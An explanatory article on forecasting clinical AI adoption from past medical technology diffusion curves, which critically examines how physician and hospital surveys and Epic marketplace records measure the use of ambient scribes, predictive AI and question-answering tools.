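# Forecasting clinical AI adoption from past medical technology diffusion curves

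## How medical technologies spread, and which AI tools are spreading now

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new tool or practice among the people and organisations that could use it. Researchers have studied it since the 1940s, first among farmers and soon afterwards among doctors. They usually plot it as a diffusion curve, which shows the share of possible users who have adopted a technology over time. Forecasters can compare the adoption of clinical AI with the curves of older medical technologies, from antibiotics to computerised records. Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians and hospitals care for patients and document that care.

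*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey, taken when ChatGPT had been public for less than two years. It found that 31.5% of hospitals already used a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text, inside their patient-record software, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. By contrast, *Disseminating innovations in health care* (2003), a review in the medical journal JAMA, reported that even innovations with good evidence behind them often spread slowly beyond the place that first made them work, if they spread at all. The difference could come from AI itself, from the new figures measuring something easier than the adoption of earlier technologies, or from both. Adoption here means the point at which a clinician or organisation starts using a technology, under a stated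 definition of use, so adoption figures depend heavily on that definition.

### The S-curve

Hybrid corn is the textbook case of diffusion, and it is easier to follow than any medical example. Hybrid seed, made by crossing unlike strains, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the seed farmers had been planting. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* reports that it left the experimental stage around 1927. Practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later, though some had started ten years or more before others.

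At first, most farmers doubted that hybrid corn seed was any good. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) noted that almost no farmers planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time they tried them, testing them on a small part instead. As the doubts faded, many farms switched within a few seasons. Then the pace slowed because few farmers remained to convert. On a graph, adoption over time forms a stretched-out S, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again.

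Griliches summarised each region's curve by its starting date, its slope and its ceiling, which is the highest share of users a technology will ever reach. The ceiling can be well below 100%. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was planted with hybrids, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share levelled off between 30 and 60%, because the seed was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation. Griliches added that a ceiling can move when the product improves, which makes it harder to forecast adoption of software that changes every few months.

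The speed of adoption is usually measured by the 10-to-90 time, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If the ceiling in western Kansas was 50% of corn land, the 10-to-90 time is the number of years hybrids took to go from 5% to 45% of corn land. This measure leaves out the first few enthusiasts and the last few holdouts, who can lengthen a curve by years but are of little use in forecasting.

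Corn also shows two ways to misread an adoption curve. The first is to mistake a delay in supply for reluctance to adopt. Parts of Iowa reached the 10% mark in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia reached it only after 1948, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. The second is to overlook depth of use, meaning how often, and for how much of the work, an adopter uses the technology. A farmer with one trial plot counted as an adopter even if most of the farm still grew the old corn.

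### Who adopts first, and what speeds adoption

The sociologist Everett Rogers reviewed several hundred diffusion studies in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) and sorted adopters into five groups by when they adopt. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority and late majority 34% each, and laggards the last 16%. Rogers got these percentages by dividing up a bell curve, so the labels show when people adopted, not why. Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004) list the belief that adoption patterns reflect fixed personality traits among the mistakes of early diffusion research in *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, a review commissioned by the UK health department. Writers on health AI also use the labels loosely. Everson and colleagues call every hospital that was using generative AI in 2024 an "early adopter", which makes that group about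 twice as large as Rogers's first two groups combined.

Rogers's list of features is more useful to a forecaster. According to Rogers, a technology spreads faster if it has a clear advantage over current options, fits people's existing work and values, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and produces visible results. The antibiotic tetracycline had all five features. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) re-examined a famous study of its spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities after its launch in November 1953. The drug caused fewer side effects than its rivals and belonged to a family of drugs that doctors already knew and liked. A doctor could give it to one patient with an acute infection and soon see whether it worked. Of the 121 doctors in the data, 105 had prescribed it within 17 months.

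The sociologists who first studied those doctors concluded that they prescribed the drug because their colleagues did. But the manufacturer, Lederle, had also budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, as well as visits from sales representatives. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added the volume of journal advertising to the statistical model, the apparent influence of colleagues vanished. Their advertising measure has the same value for every doctor in a given month, so it cannot show that doctors who saw more advertisements switched sooner. Their result is still enough to show that an S-shaped curve alone does not establish that a drug spread by word of mouth. A steadily falling price can produce the same curve if buyers differ in what they are willing to pay.

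In *Effects of Clinical Evaluation on the Diffusion of Medical Technology*, Fineberg likewise concluded that, across medicine, the shape of a diffusion curve does not usually show which cause produced it. Some new drugs spread rapidly from the beginning, without the usual slow start. This limits what forecasters can infer from past curves. The curve for a drug that sales representatives promoted may be a poor guide to how software delivered in an update will spread.

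The number of people who have to agree to a change also matters. Fineberg and colleagues studied three changes in anaesthetic practice. A doctor could make two of them alone, but the third, clearing waste anaesthetic gas from the air, needed a decision by the hospital. The delay between hearing about the change and making it was several years longer for the third than for the others. This is a single comparison, and the practices differed in other ways. But it fits another of Greenhalgh and colleagues' criticisms, that early researchers treated the individual adopter as the only unit worth studying even though much of health care changes by organisational decision.

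### Four kinds of clinical AI

Four kinds of AI product now in use are worth separating, partly because they differ a good deal in who has to agree to them. They also differ in how much they depend on the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or practice keeps its patient records. EHR adoption among US hospitals is now "ubiquitous", according to ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, a brief from the federal office for health information technology. Government subsidies contributed to this. An AI product that works inside the EHR therefore reaches hospitals that already have the computers, data and logins, whereas the EHR had to be introduced in hospitals that kept records on paper.

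| Kind of AI | Who decides | Who pays | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Hospital or health system | Hospital or health system | An EHR with the data the model reads |
| Ambient documentation | The organisation buys it, then each clinician chooses whether to use it | Usually the organisation | A microphone or phone, and usually a link to the EHR |
| Clinical question-answering tools | Usually the individual clinician | Advertisers, for some free products; otherwise the clinician or employer | A phone or web browser |
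| Image-reading software | Hospital, imaging department or practice | Mostly the buyer; insurers for a few uses | Digital images and a system to store and send them |

Predictive AI scores a patient's risk or classifies a case. A sepsis alert scans the EHR for signs of a dangerous reaction to infection and warns the staff. Other models estimate who will return to hospital after discharge or miss an appointment. ONC found that four in five US hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from their EHR vendor. Adopting it can then mean little more than switching on a feature, and hospitals may see the cost as modest, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), a report of a JAMA meeting on medical AI.

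The diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, were separate from hospitals' main systems, so doctors had to retype a long list of patient details. According to *Meeting the Moment*, a paper on the barriers to diagnostic AI, this extra work and a lack of incentives contributed to the programs' failure. Tools built into EHRs are easier to install, but that does not guarantee that clinicians will use them extensively. Angus and colleagues report that clinicians still have doubts about these tools' accuracy and value.

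Ambient documentation tools use the audio of a consultation to draft the clinical note. They are generative AI, which produces new text, whereas predictive AI estimates a likelihood. They rate well on the features Rogers linked to faster adoption. In their joint landscape report, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) cite pilot projects in which these tools cut documentation time by 31 to 47%. Pilots may overstate the benefit, but clinicians can quickly notice a saving of that size. Some of these products also generate bills, which gives health systems another reason to buy them.

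It is less clear whether the whole clinic gains. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) uses a mathematical model to separate two ways a doctor might use such software, with the English National Health Service (NHS) as its example. A doctor who only lets the software write the notes saves time at once, whatever colleagues do. The NHS hopes for more capacity, which requires enough doctors to change their appointment patterns that the booking system, the administrative staff and the rest of the clinic change too. Doctors in the model copy whatever is working best for their colleagues. If the number changing their appointment patterns is below a tipping point, they settle into a stable state in which everyone uses the software and nobody reorganises the clinic. This is a theoretical result, and real clinics may behave differently, but it describes how a diffusion curve could reach 100% while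 depth of use stalls.

Clinical question-answering tools are chatbots that answer clinicians' medical questions from the research literature. OpenEvidence, a prominent American example, is free to verified clinicians and earns money from advertising. A doctor can try it between patients without committee approval, a contract or a connection to the EHR. Of the four kinds, this is the most like tetracycline, because one doctor can decide alone to use it and start with one case. A hospital can also buy such a tool and place it inside the EHR, in which case the organisation makes the decision instead of the doctor.

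Image-reading software analyses scans, photographs or tissue slides. HeartFlow, for example, turns computed tomography (CT) scans into a three-dimensional picture of the heart's vessels to help doctors find blockages. Radiologists have had computer-aided detection for breast cancer since the 1990s. This kind of AI faces the most regulation. Angus and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging.

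Insurers pay nothing for most uses of clinical AI, but there are exceptions. IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, received its own billing code in 2020, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, can pay hospitals extra for using certain new technologies. Even when insurers do pay, the payment does not cover the full cost of buying, running and monitoring the software. Angus and colleagues think clinical tools outside imaging and the EHR have spread slowly mainly because health systems do not believe they are worth the money.

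### The forecasting question

For each kind of AI, a forecaster wants to know the maximum level adoption will reach, how long it will take to rise from 10% to 90% of that level, and whether that is faster than for earlier medical technologies.

The speed of adoption matters for safety because of the evidence lag, the time between wide use of a technology and reliable results on its benefits and harms. Suppose those results arrive five years after a tool passes 10% of its ceiling. On an ordinary S-curve with a 10-to-90 time of fifteen years, the tool will have reached about a third of its ceiling by then, so most eventual users can still consider the results before they start. With a 10-to-90 time of four years, well over nine in ten eventual users will have already started, and for them the results can only inform whether to change or stop what they are doing.

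Rapid uptake does not by itself show that a tool works. Fineberg observed that most diffusion studies assume people already know whether the innovation is good. That was nearly true of tetracycline, because doctors could watch the infection clear. A clinician who uses an AI scribe or chatbot sees a finished note or a fluent answer immediately, but a slightly higher rate of missed diagnoses would show up only if someone counted them across thousands of patients. Often nobody is required to, since many of these tools fall outside the FDA's oversight. Angus and colleagues describe research on the health effects of ambient documentation and similar products as very limited. They also describe a sepsis alert that hospitals adopted before any peer-reviewed evaluation had appeared. It turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

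## Reading surveys of clinicians' AI use

Estimating a ceiling or a 10-to-90 time requires a series of adoption figures, and for individual clinicians most of those figures come from surveys. A prominent American example is the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the third in a series. Its headline figures show the share of physicians using AI rising from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 81% in 2026, a period of about two and a half years. But the AMA changed what it counted after the first survey. Under a constant definition, the later figures are lower and, more importantly for a forecaster, growth speeds up instead of slowing.

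### How the AMA reached 81%

The AMA shows physicians a list of AI uses, such as translation or drafting visit notes, and asks which of them they "currently incorporate into your practice". In 2023 physicians could select one or more uses or report none, and 38% selected at least one. In 2024 the AMA added an answer for physicians who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. Its 66% figure for that year combines the 48% who selected a use with the 18% who were uncertain. The 81% figure for 2026 likewise combines 72% who selected a use with 9% who were uncertain.

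The uncertain group is worth recording, because a doctor who does not know what software the clinic has bought may well be using AI without realising it. But being unsure what is available is not the same as using it. The AMA's 2026 report makes this distinction in places. It labels the 81% as physicians reporting "any awareness or use", and its methods pages define explicit use as naming at least one item on the list.

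The AMA's publicity omitted that distinction. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), its press release for the same survey, gave 81% as the share of physicians who "use AI in their practices". A year earlier, *Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), a set of AMA slides, had similarly labelled the 66% as physicians using "at least one of the 15 AI use cases presented", which was true of only 48%. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025), an article for the AMA's news service, also described the 66% as users.

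| Answer in the AMA survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain what the practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| *Single uses* | | | |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
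| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

The headline figure rose by 28 points, from 38% to 66%, and then by 15. Eighteen of the first 28 points came from physicians who chose an answer that the survey had not offered the year before. According to the blog Health Populi, the AMA called that first rise "unusually fast for healthcare technology adoption". If the headline figure is read as an S-curve, it has passed its steepest stretch and is approaching a ceiling. However, the share of physicians naming at least one use rose by 10 points and then by 24, so that curve is still getting steeper.

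The stricter series is also flawed, because the 2023 survey had no "uncertain" option. Most physicians who were unsure probably reported no use, but some may have guessed at one. Without those guesses, the 2023 figure would be lower than 38%, so the real rise to 2024 could be more than 10 points. But the acceleration would disappear only if the 2023 figure fell to 24%. That would require more than a third of the physicians who named a use to have been guessing, which seems unlikely.

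The year labels can also mislead. Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2025) dates the first two surveys to August 2023 and November 2024, and the AMA ran the third between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The gaps are therefore about 15 and 14 months, not the one and two years the labels suggest. With the true dates, the share naming a use grew at about 8 points a year and then at about 20. Plotting the same figures by label gives 10 points a year and then 12, which hides most of the acceleration.

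In 2026 the AMA lengthened its list from 15 uses to 17, adding clinical chatbots for patients and simulated patients for training. This can only raise the share of physicians who report at least one use, but probably not by much, because the longer list adds only those who use a new item and none of the old ones.

The AMA also began to count people who had not finished the questionnaire. Of the 1,692 physicians in the 2026 survey, 1,342 answered the question about use, and 72% of those named a use. If none of the other 350 used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 57%, and if all of them did, it would be 78%. Neither extreme is likely, and even the lower one is well above the 48% of 2024. The change therefore makes the size of the recent rise less certain but cannot explain all of it.

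### One use at a time

The 72% includes every physician who named at least one of 17 quite different uses. The most common was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 28% used AI to document visits and 17% to help with diagnosis. So most of the American doctors surveyed used some kind of AI at work, but no single use was reported by half of them.

Individual uses have also grown at different speeds. Research summaries, the closest item to clinical question-answering tools, tripled from 13% to 39% in 14 months. Visit documentation, the closest to ambient documentation, rose by 7 percentage points in the same period and by 8 in the period before. Most of the recent acceleration therefore comes from tools that summarise research or charts. A forecaster who fits one curve to all AI use will get poor forecasts for both ambient documentation and question-answering tools.

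The AMA reports that the average number of AI uses per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. Most of this increase came from more physicians using AI, rather than from each user adding uses. The average must include physicians who use no AI, because the seven most common uses alone add up to 1.8 per respondent, more than an average of 2.3 among users only would allow. Dividing each average by the share who named a use gives about 2.9 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026, a small increase even though respondents had a longer list to choose from. Established users may have added more uses while new users started with one or two and pulled the average down, but the published figures do not separate the two groups.

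Some items on the list also describe tools that a clinic runs. In 2024, 10% of physicians said they had incorporated a customer-service chatbot for patients, but a doctor who ticks that box may never have used the chatbot. The AMA asks physicians to answer for their main place of practice, so its figures mix what doctors do themselves with what their employers have installed.

### Who answers

For a random sample of 1,342 physicians, the margin of error on a figure of 72% would be about 2.4 percentage points in either direction. That calculation accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that physicians who use AI are as likely to answer a questionnaire about it as those who don't. The AMA's report gives no response rate, so readers cannot tell how much a difference in response could have biased the figure.

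A German survey is an extreme example of a skewed sample. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) found that 32% of 498 doctors had used AI for medical purposes. The German Radiological Society helped distribute the questionnaire, and 61% of respondents were radiologists, whose specialty has the most AI products. The survey also ran from February 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Plotting the result under its publication year would place it more than three years too late and make Germany look far behind.

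Several papers report high percentages that look like response rates but measure something else. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians* (Shi, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 85% of the 4,725 physicians who clicked on the invitation completed the survey. The paper doesn't report how many saw the invitation and ignored it. The sample was also mostly senior, with 73% being chief or associate chief physicians.

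In *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed British general practitioners (GPs) through a professional website that gave each respondent a £7.50 shopping voucher. They report a participation rate of 94% and a completion rate of 95%. But of the 9,392 GPs who logged in while the website was showing the invitation, 1,004 completed the survey, or 11% at most. The website closed the survey after about 1,000 responses, so some of the others may have come too late. Blease and colleagues say they could not calculate a conventional response rate.

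The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, ran the best-designed of these surveys, which covered primary care doctors in ten countries in 2025. *Methodology Report 2025 International Health Policy Survey of Primary Care Physicians* (Rapoport, Manley and colleagues, 2025) describes random samples, mostly from national registers and directories, and weighting to correct for groups that answered less often. Response rates still ranged from 42.0% in the United Kingdom to 5.6% in France, with 19.9% in the United States, 16.1% in Canada and 9.6% in New Zealand. Weighting can correct for having too few young or rural doctors, but not for having too few who are uninterested in AI among doctors of the same age and region.

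A low response rate biases a survey's estimate of AI use only if users and non-users respond at different rates. If 40% of doctors use AI and users are twice as likely to answer as non-users, the survey will show 57%. This bias distorts the pace of adoption less than the level. If it is the same in every survey, it doubles the measured odds of use (the ratio of users to non-users) each time. On a standard S-curve that rises to 100%, those odds grow by a constant percentage each year, so doubling them shifts the whole curve earlier without changing the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. If that time is five years, the shift is about nine months. A series with a steady bias can therefore still give a reasonable estimate of speed, which is a good reason to prefer repeated surveys with the same method over a more impressive single survey.

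### What counts as use

*Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024), the first paper in the British series, found that 20% of GPs had used generative AI in clinical practice by February 2024. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) found 25% in January 2025, and the figure for January 2026 was 52%. The survey question is whether GPs have "ever" purposely used the technology to help with any aspect of clinical practice. A GP who tried ChatGPT on a single letter and gave up therefore counts the same as one who uses a scribe in every consultation, much as a farmer with one trial plot of hybrid corn counted as an adopter. A GP who has answered yes should not later answer no, so this measure cannot record doctors giving up on a tool.

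Much of the jump in 2026 probably reflects the arrival of ambient documentation tools. In 2025, 44 GPs mentioned one such tool, Heidi Health, under "other". In 2026 it had its own category and 242 GPs chose it, about a quarter of everyone who answered. Some of that increase may come from listing it by name, since people recognise a name more easily than they recall one. The 2026 paper gives the overall rise as 24 points, although 25% to 52% is a rise of 27.

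The AMA's wording, "currently incorporate", is stricter than "ever" because it should exclude people who have stopped, but it doesn't measure how often physicians use AI. The AMA asked about frequency only for use outside work, and found that 35% of physicians use AI daily and 12% never do. That question covers customer-service chatbots and AI-assisted internet searches. The report presents the answers as a further sign that routine AI use is embedded in physicians' daily lives. A hurried reader could easily take the 35% for daily use in the clinic, for which the survey has no figure.

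Willingness to use AI is an even weaker measure of actual use. Shi and colleagues found that more than 90% of Chinese physicians were willing to use medical AI, but that is little evidence of how many had used it. Forecasts based on doctors' stated plans have other problems.

Percentages can also refer to different groups of doctors. Zhang (2026), in *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork*, reports that 68% of Canadian family doctors with access to an AI scribe use it frequently. The same memo reports that 9.2% of all family doctors were actively using these tools in August 2025. The figures can both be right because the first excludes doctors without a scribe. The 9.2% is the relevant figure for a diffusion curve, while the 68% is useful for measuring depth of use among doctors who already have the tool.

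The British surveys are easy to misread in a similar way. Among GPs who used generative AI, the share using it to suggest possible diagnoses barely changed, from 27% in 2025 to 28% in 2026. Among all GPs, the share doubled from 7% to 14% because there were twice as many users.

### Use that nobody reports

Some doctors use AI without telling their employer. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* analysed answers from 2,108 British GPs in 2025, 28% of whom used AI tools in their clinical work. Of all respondents, 13% used only tools their practice supplied, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. A survey that asked practices which tools they supply would miss the 11%. This is one reason surveys of hospitals and surveys of doctors can disagree without either being wrong.

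An anonymous survey can catch some of this use, but doctors may still keep quiet about a tool their employer forbids. In a 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI reported more use than those whose employers had not. Only 35 GPs reported a ban, so the result is fragile. It may arise because employers ban a tool after they discover staff using it, or because GPs who use AI are more likely to find out what the rules are. In any case, a ban is poor evidence that nobody in a practice uses AI.

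Doctors can also fail to report AI because they don't know they are using it. Lozovatsky reports that in the AMA's 2024 survey, 54% of physicians were to some degree unsure whether they used AI for administrative work, and 42% were unsure about clinical work. Far fewer, 18%, chose "uncertain" on the list of uses. The problem is likely to be worst for predictive AI, which is often built into the EHR and may look like any other alert. Surveys of clinicians are better suited to measuring the use of tools that a person has to open or switch on.

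Rising awareness can look like rising adoption for the same reason. If a hospital has run a prediction model since 2022 and its doctors learn in 2025 that it counts as AI, a survey will record new users although use of the model hasn't changed. The AMA's report warns that this may explain part of the growth between its surveys.

### Surveys from companies that sell AI

Several widely circulated surveys come from companies with AI products for clinicians. Elsevier, the publisher of *The Lancet*, sells a question-answering tool called ClinicalKey AI and also runs the annual Clinician of the Future survey. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* (2025), the 2025 edition found that the number of health workers using AI had nearly doubled in a year and that most of them relied on general products such as ChatGPT instead of tools made for medicine.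 The second finding could help Elsevier sell ClinicalKey AI, but it may well be true, since ChatGPT was also the most common tool among British GPs.

Wolters Kluwer is in a similar position, since it publishes UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult, and sells an AI version of it. When Blease and colleagues discuss unofficial use, they cite the company's 2026 report on "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval. The web address they give for the report is among the company's product pages for AI decision support. Doximity, a professional network for American doctors, surveys them about AI and also offers its own chatbot and scribe. Its members have already chosen to join a digital service, so they may be readier than other doctors to try new software.

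A commercial interest is more likely to affect which customers receive a questionnaire, which questions it contains and which result goes into the headline than to produce a false figure. Elsevier's survey also found that fewer than one in five clinicians used AI for clinical decisions, a result that does little to help sales. Organizations with no product to sell can also write careless headlines. The AMA, a professional association, turned "awareness or use" into "use". Funding can be mixed as well. The Nuffield Trust is an independent research charity, but Optum UK, a health technology company, helped pay for its focus groups and the preparation of its report.

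### Comparing countries

The surveys give very different shares for different countries, but they also differ in whom they asked, when, and about what.

| Country and source | Fieldwork | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AMA | Jan–Feb 2026 | 1,342 physicians | Names at least one of 17 current uses | 72% |
| New Zealand, Zhang | Mar–Sep 2025 | 363 primary care doctors | Uses AI in some capacity | 55% |
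| Canada, Zhang | Mar–Sep 2025 | 1,797 primary care doctors | Uses AI in some capacity | 46% |
| United Kingdom, Blease and colleagues | Jan 2026 | 1,004 GPs on a professional website | Has ever used generative AI in clinical practice | 52% |
| United Kingdom, Nuffield Trust | 2025 | 2,108 GPs | Currently uses AI tools in clinical practice | 28% |
| Germany, Heinrichs and colleagues | Feb 2021–Jan 2022 | 498 doctors, mostly radiologists | Has used AI for medical purposes | 32% |

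This table is not a sound basis for ranking the countries. The two British figures differ by 24 points, and much of that gap may be real growth between 2025 and 2026. Their samples also differ. The Nuffield Trust's data come from a survey of members of the Royal College of General Practitioners, according to RCGP's *GP Voice Survey 2025 Findings Report* (2025). The earlier website survey, from January 2025, found 25%, close to the Nuffield Trust's 28%, but that agreement is partly luck because the website survey asked about any past use of generative AI, while the Nuffield Trust asked about current use of any AI.

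Comparing New Zealand with Canada is fairer, because the Commonwealth Fund asked both countries' doctors the same questions in the same months. New Zealand ranked first of the ten countries, but its figure comes from 363 doctors, with a response rate below 10%. The national college of GPs also promoted the survey in its weekly bulletin, offering early results as an incentive to take part. New Zealand's GPs may really lead, but the nine-point gap could also appear if enthusiasts were modestly overrepresented among those who answered.

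The Commonwealth Fund survey is also a check on the AMA's figures. Zhang reports that Canada's 46% was the second-highest share, so the figure for American primary care doctors in 2025 was at most that. A straight line between the AMA's 48% in November 2024 and its 72% in January 2026 gives about 60% in mid-2025. The AMA also surveyed specialists, and its list of 17 prompts may have reminded doctors of uses that a general question would miss. Those differences could explain the gap of 14 points or more. The AMA survey could also have attracted a larger share of AI users than the Commonwealth Fund's did. Until someone asks the same doctors both questions, a forecaster should treat the AMA's 72% as the upper part of a range.

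The surveys agree much more closely on clinical decisions. In early 2026, 17% of physicians surveyed by the AMA used AI to assist with diagnosis, and 14% of British GPs in the website survey had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 28% of AI users, or about 8% of all the GPs who answered, used it to support clinical decisions. Elsevier's figure was under one in five. The questions differ, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise research on a drug may also be making a decision with it. But in each survey, a clear majority of doctors who used AI did not report using it for diagnosis or clinical decisions.

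### A checklist for judging a survey

1. Find the exact question and all the possible answers, and check which answers the headline adds together.
2. Record when the doctors answered, and plot that date instead of the year of publication.
3. Check whether each percentage refers to all clinicians, to users, or to clinicians with access to the tool, and convert it to a share of all clinicians.
4. Note whether "use" means ever, currently or daily, and whether it covers private life as well as work.
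5. Look for the figure for the single kind of AI you want to forecast.
6. Divide the number of completed answers by the number of people invited. If the second number is missing, treat the response rate as unknown, whatever other rates the paper reports.
7. Before calculating growth, compare the questionnaires from each year for new answers, longer lists and new rules about whom to count.
8. Find out who paid for the survey and what they sell, and look for a second survey from someone with different interests.

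## Counting hospitals, active users and billed procedures

Some adoption figures do not depend on what clinicians say about themselves. Hospitals can report which tools they run, software companies know which customers have installed a product and how often people open it, and insurers receive bills for a few AI procedures. These sources count different units, and the adoption rate depends heavily on the unit. In 2025, 73% of US hospitals reported using ambient documentation. A few months later, 28% of physicians in the AMA's survey reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, even though that category is broader than ambient documentation.

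### Hospital surveys

The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, sends hospitals a yearly questionnaire on information technology. It goes to the chief executive, with a request that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. The federal health IT office has used the survey to track EHRs since 2008 and has figures on AI from 2023 onwards. Between 51% and 58% of general hospitals answered in each of the last three rounds. Researchers weight the answers to match the national mix of hospital sizes, owners and regions, but keen users of AI may still be overrepresented, as they may be in the surveys of doctors.

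The 31.5% that Everson and colleagues reported for 2024 covers only language models built into the EHR, a definition they chose to capture tools that the organisation itself had installed in its staff's daily work. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals had generative AI in the next round, "more than double" the 2024 rate. But the 77% includes tools that run outside the EHR. Under the earlier definition the figure is 61%, so adoption nearly doubled. Because of the same mismatch, the paper also overstates how far adoption exceeded hospitals' plans.

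The rise from 31.5% to 61% in about twelve months is still very large, and it may be an underestimate because the AHA narrowed its question. In 2024 it asked whether the "hospital or health system" used such a model, so a hospital without one could answer yes if its parent organisation used one. The 2025 question covered only "your hospital".

The figures for predictive AI are harder to combine into one series. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals with predictive AI in their EHR rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Richwine and colleagues give 57% for 2025. Plotting the three figures together would suggest that one hospital in seven had stopped using predictive AI within a year.

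The treatment of hospitals that answered "don't know" explains little of the drop. Chang and colleagues left them out, while the 2025 paper counts them as non-users, but Everson and colleagues' tables for 2024 also count them as non-users and still show 68.5% of hospitals with predictive models in the EHR. The wording of the question probably matters more. The earlier version covered models "embedded in or launched by" the EHR, which would include a separate program that opens from the patient's record. In 2025 the AHA asked about models integrated into the EHR and then about models that were not, so a hospital with such a program could have moved from one group to the other without changing anything.

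A broader measure avoids that boundary by counting a hospital as a user if it reports any predictive model or any predictive use, such as a sepsis alert. Before weighting, 81% of hospitals in the 2024 analysis and at least 78% in the 2025 analysis meet this definition, so the share using predictive AI probably stayed about flat.

| AHA survey measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in the EHR | – | 31.5% | 61% |
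| Generative AI, in the EHR or outside it | – | – | 77% |
| Ambient documentation | – | – | 73% |
| Predictive AI in the EHR, "don't know" left out | 66% | 71% | – |
| Predictive AI in the EHR, "don't know" counted as no | – | 68.5% | 57% |
| Predictive AI, in the EHR or outside it | – | 76% | 69% |

The correct figure for predictive AI in the last row is 69%, which appears in the main table and conclusion of the 2025 paper. The paper's results section gives 66%, but an appendix table shows that this is the share of hospitals using predictive and generative AI together. The 76% for 2024 also includes hospitals that named a predictive use without reporting a model in the EHR, so the fall to 69%, like the fall to 57%, is not a real decline.

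Of the 1,760 hospitals that reported using generative AI in 2025, 1,680 used it for ambient documentation. Suggesting billing codes was the next most common use, at 45% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The 2024 analysis did not separate generative AI by use, so the AHA figures cover ambient documentation for only one year, which is too little to draw a diffusion curve.

Hospitals also tend to decide in groups. About 71% of them belong to a multi-hospital system, and Richwine and colleagues found that membership raised the chance of using generative AI by 16 percentage points after adjusting for size, location and finances. Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals that got their predictive AI only from sources other than their EHR vendor, the share using it for billing rose by 60 percentage points in a single year, to 73%. They attribute such jumps partly to whole systems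 adopting at once. These group decisions can make a national adoption curve climb in steps. A forecaster who fits a smooth S-curve to it will be too confident, because a few thousand hospitals represent far fewer separate decisions.

### Epic's marketplace records

Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the United States, runs an online marketplace for other companies' software. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) used it, rather than a survey, to count hospitals adopting ambient documentation tools. The marketplace listed 12 such products in June 2025. With Epic's permission, Yang and Graetz obtained the names of the health systems that had installed or were installing at least one, and matched these to individual hospitals. Of the 2,784 hospitals that used Epic, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted an ambient tool. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge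 and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80% of the installations.

This method doesn't depend on a response rate, but two of its rules can overstate adoption. A hospital system that has signed up but not yet started counts as an adopter. Every hospital in a system also counts once any part of the system is adopting, so a system with twenty hospitals that tries a scribe in one clinic adds twenty to the total. Yang and Graetz list partial rollout among the study's limitations.

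These rules should make the marketplace figure higher than the AHA's, but it is about ten percentage points lower. Comparing Epic hospitals with the others makes the gap harder to explain. Epic hospitals make up 53% of the AHA's weighted sample, so if 62.6% of them had ambient documentation, about 85% of the other hospitals would need it for the national figure to reach 73%. But Richwine and colleagues found that Epic hospitals were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI overall.

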